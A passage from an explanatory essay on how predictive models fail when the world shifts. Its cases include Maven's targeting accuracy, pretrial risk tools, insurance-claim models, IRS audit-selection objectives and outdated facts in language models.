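The comparison with soldiers also leaves out Maven's main advantage. Its developers told Manson that the test was not like-for-like, because the algorithms could search far more ground than any person and pass what they found to a human to check. Probasco found that a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven could match the performance of a 2003 Iraq war cell of more than 2,000. According to Kraus, the corps used Maven to send Ukraine 267 possible targets on its busiest day. A system that misses many tanks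 can still be very useful if nobody would otherwise look at most of the images.

### Whether the training data was the cause

The best evidence on the cause comes from Manson's interviews. She told The Wire China that algorithms that had become good enough in desert conditions fell to 30 per cent accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green and the objects were different. *Point, click, destroy* puts the earlier success rate, in Afghanistan, at 70 per cent. In Ukraine, the algorithms could not recognise objects in snow. They also could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so they could not help assess damage.

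Detection scores had fallen to between 10 and 30 per cent. The team then collected satellite images of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv and had the companies retrain their algorithms, and the scores began to recover. This rough experiment makes the lack of suitable training images a documented cause of the failures in early 2022, although the evidence comes from people involved and not from a published test.

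Missing training data is the likely cause of the snow figure published in 2024, but no public test has compared otherwise identical models trained with and without snowy images. Even in 2022, retraining was not the only change, because in 2021 and 2022 Maven's staff also cut more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. A drop in accuracy alone does not show which kind of shift caused it. The tanks without turrets may not be a case of covariate shift, because if the old label "tank" meant any tank and the new question is whether the tank can still fight, the correct answer for the same picture has changed.

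Filling a gap in coverage takes time. Training a single algorithm might require 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*. Manson pointed out that a delay would matter most in the opening days of a war, when commanders would most want the speed AI is supposed to give them.

To prepare for a possible conflict with China, the military began a large effort in 2023 to collect images of Chinese vessels. When Maven's staff wanted to build an algorithm for hunting submarines, they found that the hard drives on the Navy's P-8 patrol planes were wiped after every mission. The planes had been hunting submarines for years, but nobody had seen a reason to keep the recordings. After some resistance, the Navy agreed to supply such data, and the team added hundreds of thousands of inputs from ships, buoys and port cameras. One defence official told Manson that the US was watching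 the Chinese military "all the time" to get training data. This is close to what Spirk had asked for in 2020.

Maven's staff showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that could recognise a Chinese destroyer, but Manson learned that accuracy at sea was still disappointing despite an enormous amount of data. Some of the vessels carry only one camera, and a drop of spray on its lens can interrupt tracking. More images of Chinese ships would not solve that problem, but images taken through wet lenses might help.

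### Maven in 2026

The military now relies on Maven far more than it did when Bloomberg published those figures. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said Maven had helped the US strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran. In March, the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered officials to make Maven a programme of record, with dedicated funding, by the end of the fiscal year.

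Access to Maven has continued to spread. The Marine Corps moved to open more accounts after new licences took effect on 1 October (Vincent (2026), *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*), and the Coast Guard is pursuing the system too (Harper (2026), *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*). Stanley said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data (Croxton (2026), *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). Gaps in its training data probably matter more as a result, because fewer separate tools remain that might detect what Maven misses.

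User numbers and strike counts measure how much the military uses Maven, not how often it is right. The war with Iran is also a weak test of its coverage, because much of Iran is dry, open country like the places where Maven's first training video came from. Developers have had more than two years to retrain the models since Bloomberg published its figures of 60 and 30 per cent, so those figures are probably out of date. They are still evidence that accuracy in one setting can be a poor guide to accuracy in another.

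### Ninety per cent confident, 25 per cent correct

Unfamiliar images are more dangerous to soldiers when a model stays confident as its accuracy falls. Air Force Major General Daniel Simpson described such a case in 2021, as Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. He said that an experimental target-recognition program first received data from a sensor looking for a single missile at an oblique angle. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. The program was right about 25 per cent of the time but was 90 per cent confident in its answers.

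Simpson said the program "was confidently wrong" and blamed the people who had "fed it the wrong training data". He is probably right, but the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, and he did not describe a test that separated their effects or give a sample size. Military Times later wrote that the program had scored 25 per cent "in real conditions", but Simpson was describing an experiment.

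According to the Defense One report, a military may have a great deal of one kind of imagery, such as overhead pictures, and very little of any other kind because the others were not useful on the battlefield. Carmakers can fill such a gap by sending out more cars to photograph pedestrians from new angles, but a military would find it much harder to get close to Chinese or Russian missiles.

The program's high confidence is less surprising in light of how a classifier calculates it. With two classes, the probability depends only on the difference between the model's raw scores for them:

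probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−difference))

A difference of 2.2 gives a probability of 0.90. Suppose this difference is proportional to one measurement, such as the length of a bright stripe in the image. If a new camera angle makes the stripe twice as long as any in the training images, the difference doubles to 4.4 and the probability rises to 0.99. The stripe's unusual length makes the model more confident, and nothing in the formula measures how much an image differs from the training data.

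Real networks combine many measurements, and their confidence often falls somewhat on unfamiliar images. But ordinary training does not guarantee this, because it only rewards correct answers on the training images. Calibration checks often have the same weakness, because developers run them on images from the same collection. A model could pass such a check perfectly on oblique images and still be badly wrong about overhead ones.

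A confidence cut-off would not have helped in Simpson's test either. If the program was about 90 per cent confident in every answer, a rule that hid answers below 80 per cent would have hidden none, although three in four were wrong. Lowering every score to match the true accuracy would make the probabilities more realistic, but measuring that accuracy would first require labelled images from the new angle. It would also leave the answers ranked in the same order of confidence.

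People who check a model's detections can catch some of these errors if they take the time. Kraus quotes an officer who described agreeing with Maven's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Even careful checking catches mainly false alarms, because a missed tank isn't marked on the screen. The equivalent in the invented agency's reading queue is an unfamiliar espionage report that the model confidently scores as irrelevant.

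## When the same evidence no longer means the same thing

A model can also be wrong about material it has seen thousands of times. Although a foreign intelligence service is behind the sensor purchase, the report about it may look exactly like hundreds of archived reports about a bomb-making network that has since collapsed. This is concept shift, or in symbols:

p_new(y | x) ≠ p_old(y | x) for at least some inputs x

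Label shift also changes p(y | x), but in a fixed pattern. With two classes, it multiplies every item's odds by the same number. The term "concept shift" is most useful for changes that break this pattern, such as when one clue becomes a stronger sign of espionage while another becomes a weaker one. Engineers cannot correct for such a change with a single weight for each class.

### Identical inputs, opposite answers

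Unlabelled data alone cannot reveal concept shift. Suppose the invented agency receives only two kinds of purchase report, in equal numbers: purchases through trading companies and orders placed directly with manufacturers. The buyers it is looking for used to go through trading companies but now mostly order directly.

| Purchase | Share of reports, then and now | Relevant then | Relevant now |
|---|---|---|---|
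| Through a trading company | 50%, 50% | 90% | 10% |
| Directly from the manufacturer | 50%, 50% | 10% | 90% |

The inputs and the model's scores have the same distributions as before. The model still gives 0.90 to every purchase through a trading company and 0.10 to every direct one. Half of all reports are still relevant. But the reports at the top of the reading queue are now mostly irrelevant, and the model's AUC has fallen from 0.90 to 0.10.

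A more sophisticated test would not help. Any test on unlabelled reports depends only on p(x), which is the same in both periods, so it would raise an alarm exactly as often when the answers have reversed as when nothing has changed. In this extreme case, a few labels would be enough to detect the reversal. If an analyst read five of the trading-company reports, the chance of finding at most one relevant would be 92 per cent under the new figures and about 1 in 2,200 under the old ones.

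Concept shift often comes with visible changes, such as new names or wording. But the same changes can occur under covariate shift, when the old link between evidence and outcome still holds. To tell the two apart, someone has to know how recent cases turned out. Courts and insurers often know this, so they have some of the best evidence on concept shift.

### Zombie predictions

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until trial. Many judges receive a score that estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. The score comes from a pretrial risk assessment tool, often a short table of points that researchers derive from the records of earlier defendants.

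*Danger Ahead* (Koepke and Robinson, 2018) argues that many pretrial risk assessment tools produce "zombie predictions". Bail reforms can make defendants more likely to return to court, for example through reminders and support services. Records from before the reforms do not reflect this, so a tool trained on them may overestimate risk. Judges might then detain people whom the reforms had made safe to release.

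The error can differ between groups. Suppose 40 per cent of defendants who had missed an earlier court date used to miss another, compared with 30 per cent of defendants with an outstanding warrant. Many in the first group had forgotten, so reminders cut their rate to 15 per cent but the second group's only to 28 per cent. The old tool now overestimates the risk for both groups and ranks them in the wrong order. If reminders had reduced everyone's odds by the same factor, the order would still be right.

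Koepke and Robinson inferred the problem from how the tools learn and what the reforms achieve. They did not measure a tool's errors before and after a reform, and they write only that the old data may cause systematic overestimates.

The evidence from Colorado fits that caution. Researchers created the state's tool in 2012 from the records of 2,000 defendants. It sorts people into four risk categories, and in the original data 95 per cent of defendants in the lowest category appeared in court, compared with 51 per cent in the highest. Terranova and Ward (2020), in *Colorado Pretrial Assessment Tool Validation Project Final Report*, tested it on 3,386 cases from 2015 and 2016. If defendants in each category had appeared at the original rates, 24 per cent of all defendants in these cases would have missed a court date, but 30 per cent did.

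The court took no action in about a fifth of those cases, and excluding them lowers the figure to 24 per cent. Depending on what counts as a missed date, the tool's risk estimates were therefore either about right or too low. The comparison is rough, because the later cases came from different counties and the study was not designed to isolate the effect of reminders.

The apparent importance of individual facts changed more. The original tool gave defendants 10 points for a past prison sentence and 13 for another pending case. When Terranova and Ward re-estimated the points from the newer cases, these facts were worth only 1 and 2 points, while a history of revoked bond or supervision rose from 4 to 7. But the new points ranked defendants no better than the old ones, and both sets had an AUC of 0.59. The tool's ranking ability was weak to begin with, and some of the original points may have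 reflected chance patterns in a fairly small sample.

A plausible explanation of why evidence is outdated can also be wrong. Doug Erler, a Colorado pretrial official, told the University of Northern Colorado that the tool asked people whether they had a working phone, which he said was no longer a top risk factor because most people now have one. But in the newer cases, lacking a phone was worth 6 points, compared with 5 in the original tool. Lacking a phone still meant about the same thing, but presumably fewer people lacked one, which would be covariate shift.

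In *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2021) defended the tools against broader charges of inaccuracy and racial bias. Part of their defence also applies to outdated tools. Without a tool, a judge must assess the risk alone, usually in a few minutes, and decades of research have found statistical predictions more accurate than unaided human judgement. An outdated tool may therefore be better than no tool. Desmarais and colleagues also want institutions to retest their tools at reasonable intervals, and argue that a tool's biases are much easier to fix than a person's. This is a good case for keeping the tools, but it does not show how long a tool can go without an update.

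New York City used the same pretrial assessment tool from 2003 to 2020 without updating it, according to Harvard University's *How social change brings bias to predictive models*. Researchers then tested its replacement on cases from 2014 and on cases from 2022 and 2023, after the state had reformed its bail law. Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025) report in *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* that, in the second test, 90 per cent of released defendants for whom the tool had recommended release without bail or supervision attended every court date. The tool remained useful after the reform, but this figure does not show whether it overestimates the risk for other defendants.

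Goh and colleagues also found that judges often departed from the tool's recommendations. In violent felony cases where it recommended release without conditions, judges granted it only 30 per cent of the time. They gave criminal history and unstable housing more weight than the data justified. State law requires judges to consider some factors that the tool leaves out, so not every departure was a mistake. Still, the pattern supports the argument that judges, too, can misread evidence.

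The effects of a tool are hard to separate from those of the reforms around it. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, point out that risk tools often arrive with other policy changes. A fall in missed court dates could make an old tool's predictions too high, but the way judges used the tool could also have contributed to that fall.

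### Two generations in Chicago

*Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement* (Montana, Nagin and colleagues, 2023) provides the direct measurement that the zombie-prediction argument lacked. The researchers trained models on one generation and tested them on the next. Their data came from a project that has followed children from a representative sample of Chicago neighbourhoods since the mid-1990s. The sociologist Robert Sampson, a co-author of the paper, helped launch the project.

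The study covered 1,057 people in two groups, an older one born between 1979 and 1988 and a younger one born in the mid-1990s. Montana and colleagues trained models on the older group to predict whether a person would be arrested between the ages of 17 and 24. The simpler models used sex, race, self-control, family poverty, and the marital status and immigrant generation of the person's childhood caregiver. The fuller models used 35 features, including more about the family and neighbourhood. They tried four statistical methods with each set of features.

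The models were well calibrated for the older group but predicted far too many arrests for the younger one. A simple logistic regression overestimated the probability of arrest by about 89 per cent, so a predicted risk of 40 per cent corresponded to a real risk of about 21 per cent. A version with the full set of features overestimated it by about 56 per cent. The models overpredicted in every racial group and among people with very low self-control. Leaving out drug arrests, where police have a lot of discretion, made almost no difference.

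Neil, Sampson and Nagin (2021) asked in *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories* whether information about a person's criminal record would correct such errors. When Montana and colleagues later added arrests at 17 and 18 to the same two models, this corrected only part of the errors, and the models still overestimated the risk of arrest from 19 to 24 by about 67 and 35 per cent.

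Ranking also got worse, though the evidence is less clear than for calibration. The simpler model's AUC fell from 0.726 on the older group to 0.669 on the younger group, while the fuller model's fell only from 0.730 to 0.712. The researchers also trained models on the younger group and compared which of its members the old and new models placed in the riskiest quarter. The two lists overlapped by 53 per cent on average, against 25 per cent expected by chance.

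For comparison, Montana and colleagues ranked the older group with different methods and features, and those lists overlapped by 65 to 98 per cent. They concluded that social change had caused the extra disagreement. This comparison may exaggerate the effect of social change, because the models for the older group were all trained on data from the same people. Two models trained on data from different people would disagree somewhat even if society had not changed.

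The logistic regressions also show what kind of shift took place. Such a model adds up the evidence as follows:

log odds of arrest = intercept + (coefficient 1 × feature 1) + (coefficient 2 × feature 2) + …

Adding a constant to the log odds multiplies the odds by a single number, which is what label shift does. If only the base rate of arrest had changed, only the intercept would therefore have changed, apart from sampling error. These are some of the values from models trained separately on each group:

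| | Older group | Younger group |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −0.770 | −1.696 |
| Male | 0.651 | 0.615 |
| Low self-control | 0.300 | 0.325 |
| Single caregiver | 0.162 | 0.675 |
| First-generation immigrant caregiver | −0.498 | 0.453 |

The drop in the intercept alone would reduce everyone's odds of arrest by about 60 per cent. The coefficients for being male and having low self-control were similar in both generations. But having a single caregiver became a much stronger predictor of arrest, and having an immigrant caregiver went from predicting lower risk to predicting higher risk. Correcting for the base rate would not fix the errors these changes cause. The coefficients that change depend on which features the model includes, so the table is better evidence that the links between features and arrest were unstable than of what happened to immigrant families.

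An earlier analysis of the same data attributed the difference in arrests about equally to changes in criminal behaviour and changes in policing. An arrest depends on the police as well as the person arrested, so the meaning of the label "arrested" can change even if people behave as before. In *Marked by Time*, Sampson (2026) adds lead exposure, community organisations and technology to the list of changing conditions, and argues against "timeless rules for predicting risk".

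The study has limits as a guide to courts. It followed ordinary residents of one city instead of defendants, and its main models predicted arrests further ahead than many court tools do, although a version that used records from ages 17 to 21 to predict arrests from ages 22 to 24 gave similar results. The error could also change direction. Arrests of the major types fell by at least two-thirds in Chicago over the period, but many of these declines have since stopped or reversed, so a model trained on the younger generation might underestimate the risk for the next one.

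### When Medicare stopped paying

Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023), in *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, examined how common such changes are. They used insurance records from more than 1.6 million patients, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. They chose 242 outcomes, including new diagnoses, abnormal laboratory results and medical procedures, and trained models to predict whether each would occur within three months. They tested the outcomes year by year between 2015 and 2020, which produced 1,010 prediction tasks.

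For each task, they trained one model on the previous year's data and another on the current year's, then tested both on current records that neither had seen. A task counted as shifted if the newer model's AUC was higher by a statistically significant margin of more than 0.01. Because AUC measures how well a model ranks cases, a change in the base rate alone should not count as a shift.

Ji and colleagues found a shift in 98 tasks, or 9.7 per cent. Sixty-two of these were in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted medical care. Nearly all the earlier ones concerned laboratory results. In most tasks, a model trained on the previous year's data ranked patients about as well as a new one. This is reassuring about annual updates but is weak evidence about a twenty-year-old archive.

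In 93.0 per cent of tasks, the researchers found at least one subgroup affected by a shift. That figure may be too high because the search could use the outcome itself to define a subgroup, such as people aged 45 to 50 who turned out to have cancer. Two models that differ only by chance will each do better on some patients, and a search that uses outcomes can group together the patients on whom the newer model did better. Testing on new records does not fully solve this, because their outcomes also help decide who belongs to the subgroup.

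The usual check compares a model's performance this year with last year's to detect a drop, and it missed 61 of the 98 shifts. For example, the 2019 model for predicting colonoscopies had a higher AUC in 2020 than in 2019, but it was still outdated, because a model trained on 2020 data did much better.

The clearest case of concept shift involved inpatient consultations, in which a hospital patient sees another doctor for advice. Around 2019, Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, stopped covering them. The share of patients with a recorded consultation fell from 0.52 to 0.35 per cent overall, and from 7.5 to 1.8 per cent among patients with congestive heart failure, who are more likely to be on Medicare.

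Heart failure had been a strong sign that a consultation would follow, but it became a much weaker one because a payment rule changed. The patients did not necessarily need less advice. The recorded outcome had always depended partly on what Medicare would pay for, but nobody could see this in the data while the rule stayed the same. Correcting for the overall drop would have lowered the estimate for heart-failure patients only to about 5 per cent, nearly three times the new rate.

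In another case, only the filing changed. Between 2017 and 2018, laboratories switched to a new formula for estimating kidney function, and the database stored results from the two formulas under different codes. A 2017 model could correctly predict that a patient would have a low result and still be marked wrong because the result appeared under the new code. When Ji and colleagues merged the six relevant codes into one outcome, the 2017 and 2018 models performed equally well, with AUCs of about 0.91. An intelligence agency that renames its subject categories could likewise make a working model appear to fail, and could correct this by merging the old and new categories.

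### Outcomes that never arrive

Researchers could measure these changes because courts, police and insurers eventually record what happened. Judges learn whether defendants come to court, but only for those they release. Insurers receive claims within months. Even then, as Ji and colleagues acknowledge, a model can be outdated for some time before there are outcomes to show it.

An intelligence agency may never find out whether the sensor purchase was innocent. If nobody opens the report about it, the report gets no label. If an analyst opens the report and finds nothing suspicious, the analyst will label it "irrelevant", whether the buyer is an honest company or a foreign service with a good cover story.

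The labels analysts give to new reports are therefore a poor substitute for outcomes, especially if the analysts share the model's outdated assumptions. An analyst trained during the counterterrorism years may still associate trading companies with bomb-making. The output of a model trained on that analyst's old labels would match the analyst's new ones, and the agency could mistake this agreement for accuracy. Montana and colleagues similarly ask how well police, prosecutors and judges recognise that the world has changed and update their beliefs.

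Spies, unlike families in Chicago, may also change their behaviour to avoid detection. Concept shift may therefore be faster in espionage than in court records or insurance claims, though no public study has measured it.

The problem is probably worse for espionage than for terrorism. A successful terrorist attack is usually public, so an agency soon learns that it missed something, whereas successful espionage can stay hidden for years. Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who betrayed its agents to Moscow, spied for almost nine years before his arrest in 1994. A model trained on the CIA's personnel files during that time would probably have learned from him as an example of a loyal officer.

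## When the institution now values different things

Even if an agency learned how every case turned out, it would still have to decide which cases it most wanted to find. A triage model can take that decision into account by multiplying the probability of each class by the priority weight of the class and adding up the results:

score(report) = sum over classes of priority weight × P(class | report)

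The irrelevant class normally has a weight of zero. Only the ratios between the weights affect the order of the queue, because doubling every weight doubles every score. Weights of 5 for terrorism and 1 for espionage mean the agency values one terrorism find as much as five espionage finds.

### Right probabilities, old weights

Once the invented agency has corrected its base rates, report A (chemicals in a rented garage) has a 0.236 chance of concerning terrorism and a 0.055 chance of concerning espionage. For report B (a diplomat's meetings with an engineer), the chances are 0.018 and 0.429. The order then depends on the weights:

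| Weights for terrorism and espionage | Score of A | Score of B | Read first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 1 | 1.24 | 0.52 | A |
| 1 and 1 | 0.29 | 0.45 | B |
| 1 and 3 | 0.40 | 1.31 | B |

If the agency gave a terrorism find a weight of 5 and an espionage find a weight of 1 during its counterterrorism years, keeping those weights ranks A first, even though every probability is now correct. Correcting the base rates therefore doesn't update the agency's priorities. The agency can rank this pair without exact weights, because A comes first whenever a terrorism find is worth more than about 1.7 espionage finds.

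Changing only the weights would not work either. With the old base rates and the new weights of 1 and 3, A scores 0.51 and B scores 0.36, so the terrorism report still ranks first.

### What an escalation label contains

The agency can change its weights this easily only if its model gives a separate probability for each class. A model that learned from the label "escalated by an analyst" gives a single score that mixes probability with priority.

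Suppose the analysts' eagerness to escalate a report equalled the probability that it concerned a given matter times that matter's priority weight. If the result for one kind of report was 1, the report might have had a 0.2 chance of concerning a matter with a weight of 5, or a 0.5 chance of concerning one with a weight of 2. The analysts would have treated the report the same way in both cases. More escalation records would not help tell the two cases apart, because they would all reflect the same product.

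The difference matters when the government changes the weight. If the new weight is 1, the report's score should equal its probability, which could be 0.2 or 0.5. An engineer who has only the escalation records cannot tell which score is right.

Other evidence can separate the probability from the weight. If reviewers reread 100 reports of this kind and found that 20 really concerned terrorism, the probability would be 0.2 and the old weight would have to be 5. An old priority list might supply the weights instead, if analysts followed it closely. Without such evidence, users have no way to replace the old priorities with new ones, even if the model copies past analysts almost perfectly.

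### Ranking tax returns by probability or by dollars

No public study has separated values from probabilities in an intelligence agency's records, but researchers have done something similar with US tax audits. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does most audits because it suspects an error. It also audits a random sample of taxpayers almost line by line, which largely avoids the selective labels problem.

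Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, used about 72,000 of these random audits from 2010 to 2014. They trained models on three-quarters of the data and tested them on the rest. Each model ranked taxpayers, and the researchers simulated auditing the top 0.644 per cent, the average audit rate in those years.

Some of the models predicted the probability that a taxpayer had understated the tax due by more than $200. This objective gives an error of $300 the same weight as an error of $300,000. Others predicted the expected amount of the error in dollars, which makes the weight proportional to the size of the error. Scaled up to the whole country, the yearly results were as follows:

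| Ranking by | Method | Extra tax found | Audits finding no significant error | Cost to the IRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of an error | Linear method | $6.07 billion | 12.8% | $0.21 billion |
| Probability of an error | Random forest | $3.05 billion | 3.5% | $0.08 billion |
| Expected dollars | Random forest | $10.22 billion | 23.3% | $0.50 billion |

A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees. The linear method resembles what the IRS has historically used. The random forest that ranked by probability was much better than the linear method at finding people who had made an error, but it found only half as much money.

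The objective also changed who faced an audit. When the random forest ranked taxpayers by probability, it selected almost entirely lower-middle and middle-income taxpayers and nobody from the top fifth. When it ranked them by expected dollars, audit rates rose roughly in line with income. The random audits show that high earners misreport more often and by larger amounts. Black and colleagues suggest that high earners' errors are harder to predict, so a model that ranks by probability passes over them.

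Ranking by expected dollars also has drawbacks. Nearly one in four of its audits would have gone to someone with no significant error, compared with about one in 28 for the random forest that ranked by probability. A tax authority might also want to deter small errors.

Costs can also make a new objective harder to meet. The researchers estimated that the IRS spent roughly $125 million a year on audits, and auditing by expected dollars would have cost four times as much. When they limited spending to the IRS's level and selected audits from the top of each random forest's list, ranking by dollars found only $2.2 billion, compared with $3.7 billion for ranking by probability. Selecting the audits with the best return for their cost would have found far more, but nearly all of them would have been of low-income taxpayers. Auditing someone in the top tenth of incomes can cost up to 41 times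 as much as the cheapest audits.

Part of that cost difference comes from the IRS's own procedures. It audits many low-income taxpayers by mail and treats a failure to reply as an admission of error. These audits therefore look productive partly because the IRS counts unanswered letters as admissions.

Black and colleagues could not see the IRS's confidential models, so their simulations show how much the choice of objective can matter, but not how much it affected the IRS's audits.

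### Which dollars count

The objective can also matter when every model predicts dollars. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2024, first released as a working paper in January 2023), Elzayn, Smith and colleagues studied about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits. The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and addresses. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

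Much of the gap was among people who claimed the earned income tax credit (EITC), which supports workers with low to moderate incomes. Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits to train two models to select which of these claimants to audit. One ranked them by how much they had probably overclaimed in the EITC and two other refundable credits, which people can receive even if they owe no tax. The other ranked them by all the tax they had probably underreported, including tax on hidden business income. In each simulation, the researchers audited 1.45 per cent of claimants, close to the real rate.

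| | Overclaimed credits | All underreported tax | Actual audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit rate, Black claimants | 2.84% | 0.45% | 3.00% |
| Audit rate, other claimants | 1.09% | 1.71% | 1.04% |
| Average underreported tax | $5,952 | $10,164 | |
| Selected returns with underreported business income | 31.4% | 83.9% | |
| Selected returns with a wrongly claimed dependant | 33.1% | 3.6% | |

The facts and frequencies in the training data were the same for both models. Only the values in their objectives differed, with the credit objective giving no weight to unpaid tax on business income. This difference reversed which group faced more audits, even though neither model used race as an input. Black claimants more often made errors about which children they could claim, while the claimants who hid the most business income were disproportionately not Black.

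The IRS's objective may explain only part of the real gap. According to public documents, its main programme for EITC audits looked for people who were not eligible for the credits they claimed, and the simulated credit model produced audit rates close to the real ones. But if the IRS had known each claimant's true credit overclaim and selected on that basis, the gap would have been smaller, with audit rates of 2.31 and 1.23 per cent. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that prediction errors widened the real gap. For example, the birth certificates of children claimed by Black taxpayers more often lacked information about the father.

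The researchers could compare the two objectives because the random audits recorded every kind of error in dollars. An ordinary credit audit checks only a few issues, so an archive of such audits would contain little information about hidden business income. A model trained on that archive would have trouble learning the new objective even if someone gave it the right weights.

A new objective also changes the work staff must do. The IRS spends about $23 to audit an ordinary EITC return but about $370 to audit one with substantial business income. Switching the objective to total underreported tax would raise these business returns from 3 to 93 per cent of EITC audits and increase costs nearly tenfold. The extra tax found would far exceed the extra cost, but the IRS would need more time from better-trained auditors. Elzayn and colleagues warn that the change is not "as simple as swapping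 one predictive model for another".

### What the IRS has changed

The old objective had political support. The Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) explains that Congress and government watchdogs responded to reports of EITC overpayments by pressing the IRS to audit more claimants. The pressure influenced how IRS staff set the algorithms that select returns for audit. Some of the models were also old and no longer picked the most productive cases. In one workstream, the IRS had selected a fixed number of returns even as the mix of returns changed, so it switched to picking the most productive ones as they arrived.

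In August 2022 the Treasury Department told the IRS not to use new funding to raise audit rates for households earning less than $400,000. The next year, the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the Senate that the agency was considering "optimizing on broader tax issues rather than focusing on EITC overclaims", according to a letter quoted in LA Focus News' *Report finds Blacks audited three to five times more than non-Black taxpayers*. In a September letter (IRS, 2023), he promised substantially fewer postal audits of refundable credits and more attention to wealthy tax evaders. The IRS had also changed how its risk scores used information about where children live.

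EITC audits then fell quickly. TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a review by the tax agency's inspector general, reports that the division responsible for most of these audits started 183,607 of them in fiscal 2023 and 86,521 in fiscal 2024. Its other audits rose from 64,526 to 160,107. The IRS made this shift mainly by moving staff and changing quotas, which it could do without waiting for a new model.

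The selection models have changed less. A new scoring model introduced in 2024 still works within the old system for finding mistaken EITC claims. The IRS also planned two machine-learning pilots. One would replace the existing rules with a model that predicts whether taxpayers qualify for their credits, so the IRS might pursue the old objective more accurately. The other selects returns with questionable business expenses, partly to test the finding of Elzayn and colleagues. TIGTA criticised the IRS for having no measurable goals for reducing the racial disparity.

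The shift towards high earners partly reversed. The number of audits started on people with incomes above $400,000 rose from about 35,000 in fiscal 2023 to 58,000 in 2024, then fell to 43,000 in 2025, according to Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026). Audits of people with lower incomes also fell. The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts* (2026) reports that the IRS had lost about 27 per cent of its audit and collection staff in a year, and that its small-business division opened no new audits from March 2025 until the end of September. Hood's *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (September 2026) still found audits overwhelmingly concentrated at the two ends of the income scale.

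Pressure to return to the old objective may also be growing. *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the share of refundable credit payments that were improper rose from 21.9 per cent in 2024 to 26.5 per cent in 2025, when they totalled about $28.1 billion. Similar reports helped cause the earlier focus on EITC claimants. The IRS also has many more models to keep in line with its priorities. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office, counted 126 active uses of AI at the IRS in June 2025 and found that the agency had no process for ensuring that its spending on them served agency-wide goals.

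### Judgement that no list contains

Experienced analysts know things that are not in any priority list. They may know that a certain source exaggerates, or that a dull message matters because it confirms an earlier one. They also know that a plot planned for next week is more urgent than an equally likely one that has already collapsed, although both belong to the class "terrorism". A model trained on their escalations can learn some of this, but an agency would lose it by replacing those records with one weight per class.

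This is a good objection to using class weights alone, but an agency can keep the analysts' judgement without keeping their old priorities. It can ask them to record separately what a report is about, how credible it is and how serious the matter would be if true. A model can learn from these answers, and the agency can apply the current list afterwards:

score(report) = sum over classes of priority weight × P(class | report) × seriousness if it belongs to that class

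The tax studies measure seriousness by the size of the error in dollars. The priority weights determine whether credits, business income or both count. Managers can read and change these weights without retraining the model.

In some IRS audit programmes, a model ranks returns by total expected error, and examiners then decide which issues on the selected returns to pursue. These audits still use the examiners' experience, but it cannot help with returns that ranked too low to be selected.

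Separating the weights has limits too. Analysts who spent years on terrorism may underestimate how serious an espionage case is, and that bias would carry over into the new scores. The institution would also have to relabel at least a sample of the old records marked only "escalated" before a model could learn the parts separately.

The list also has to rank some threats above others, and in 2020 the House Intelligence Committee was already concerned about how the agencies ranked their requirements. If the government raises espionage to a weight of 5 and leaves terrorism at 5, the queue will be in the same order as if both weights were 1. A manager could at least see the two equal weights on the list, which would be much harder to find inside a model trained on escalations.

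## Old defaults in language models and document retrieval

An agency could try to avoid its old labels by giving its current priority list to a general-purpose language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, and asking it to rank incoming reports without training it on past escalations. But companies train these models on decades of text, much of which describes the world as it used to be. If the agency also lets the model search its archive for background, the search results add the old records to the model's input.

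### How a model holds an old fact and a new one

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a huge collection of text. Suppose 900 sentences in the collection name Smith as the head of a company and 100 name Jones, who later replaced her. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the text, so after "The head of the company is" the model might give Smith a probability of 0.90 and Jones 0.10. Because the prompt has no date, these probabilities are something like an average over all the years in the text. If nearly all the sentences that mention 2024 name Jones, the model can also learn that Jones is more likely after "In 2024, the head of the company is".

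Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, measured how often this happens. From Wikidata, a public database, they collected 8,746 cases between 2010 and 2024 in which one person replaced another as head of state, head of government, chief executive, chair or head coach. They tested each case on four open models with 1.5 billion to 8 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. One version of the question asked who holds the position. The other began with "As of" and a date in the successor's term.

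The researchers counted a conflict when a model gave the predecessor's name a higher probability than the successor's without the date, but a lower one with it. They left out cases where the successor's name stayed improbable even with the date, since the model might never have learned it. Of the remaining cases, 4.1 to 10.3 per cent were conflicts, depending on the model. For heads of state, the range was 6.6 to 23.5 per cent.

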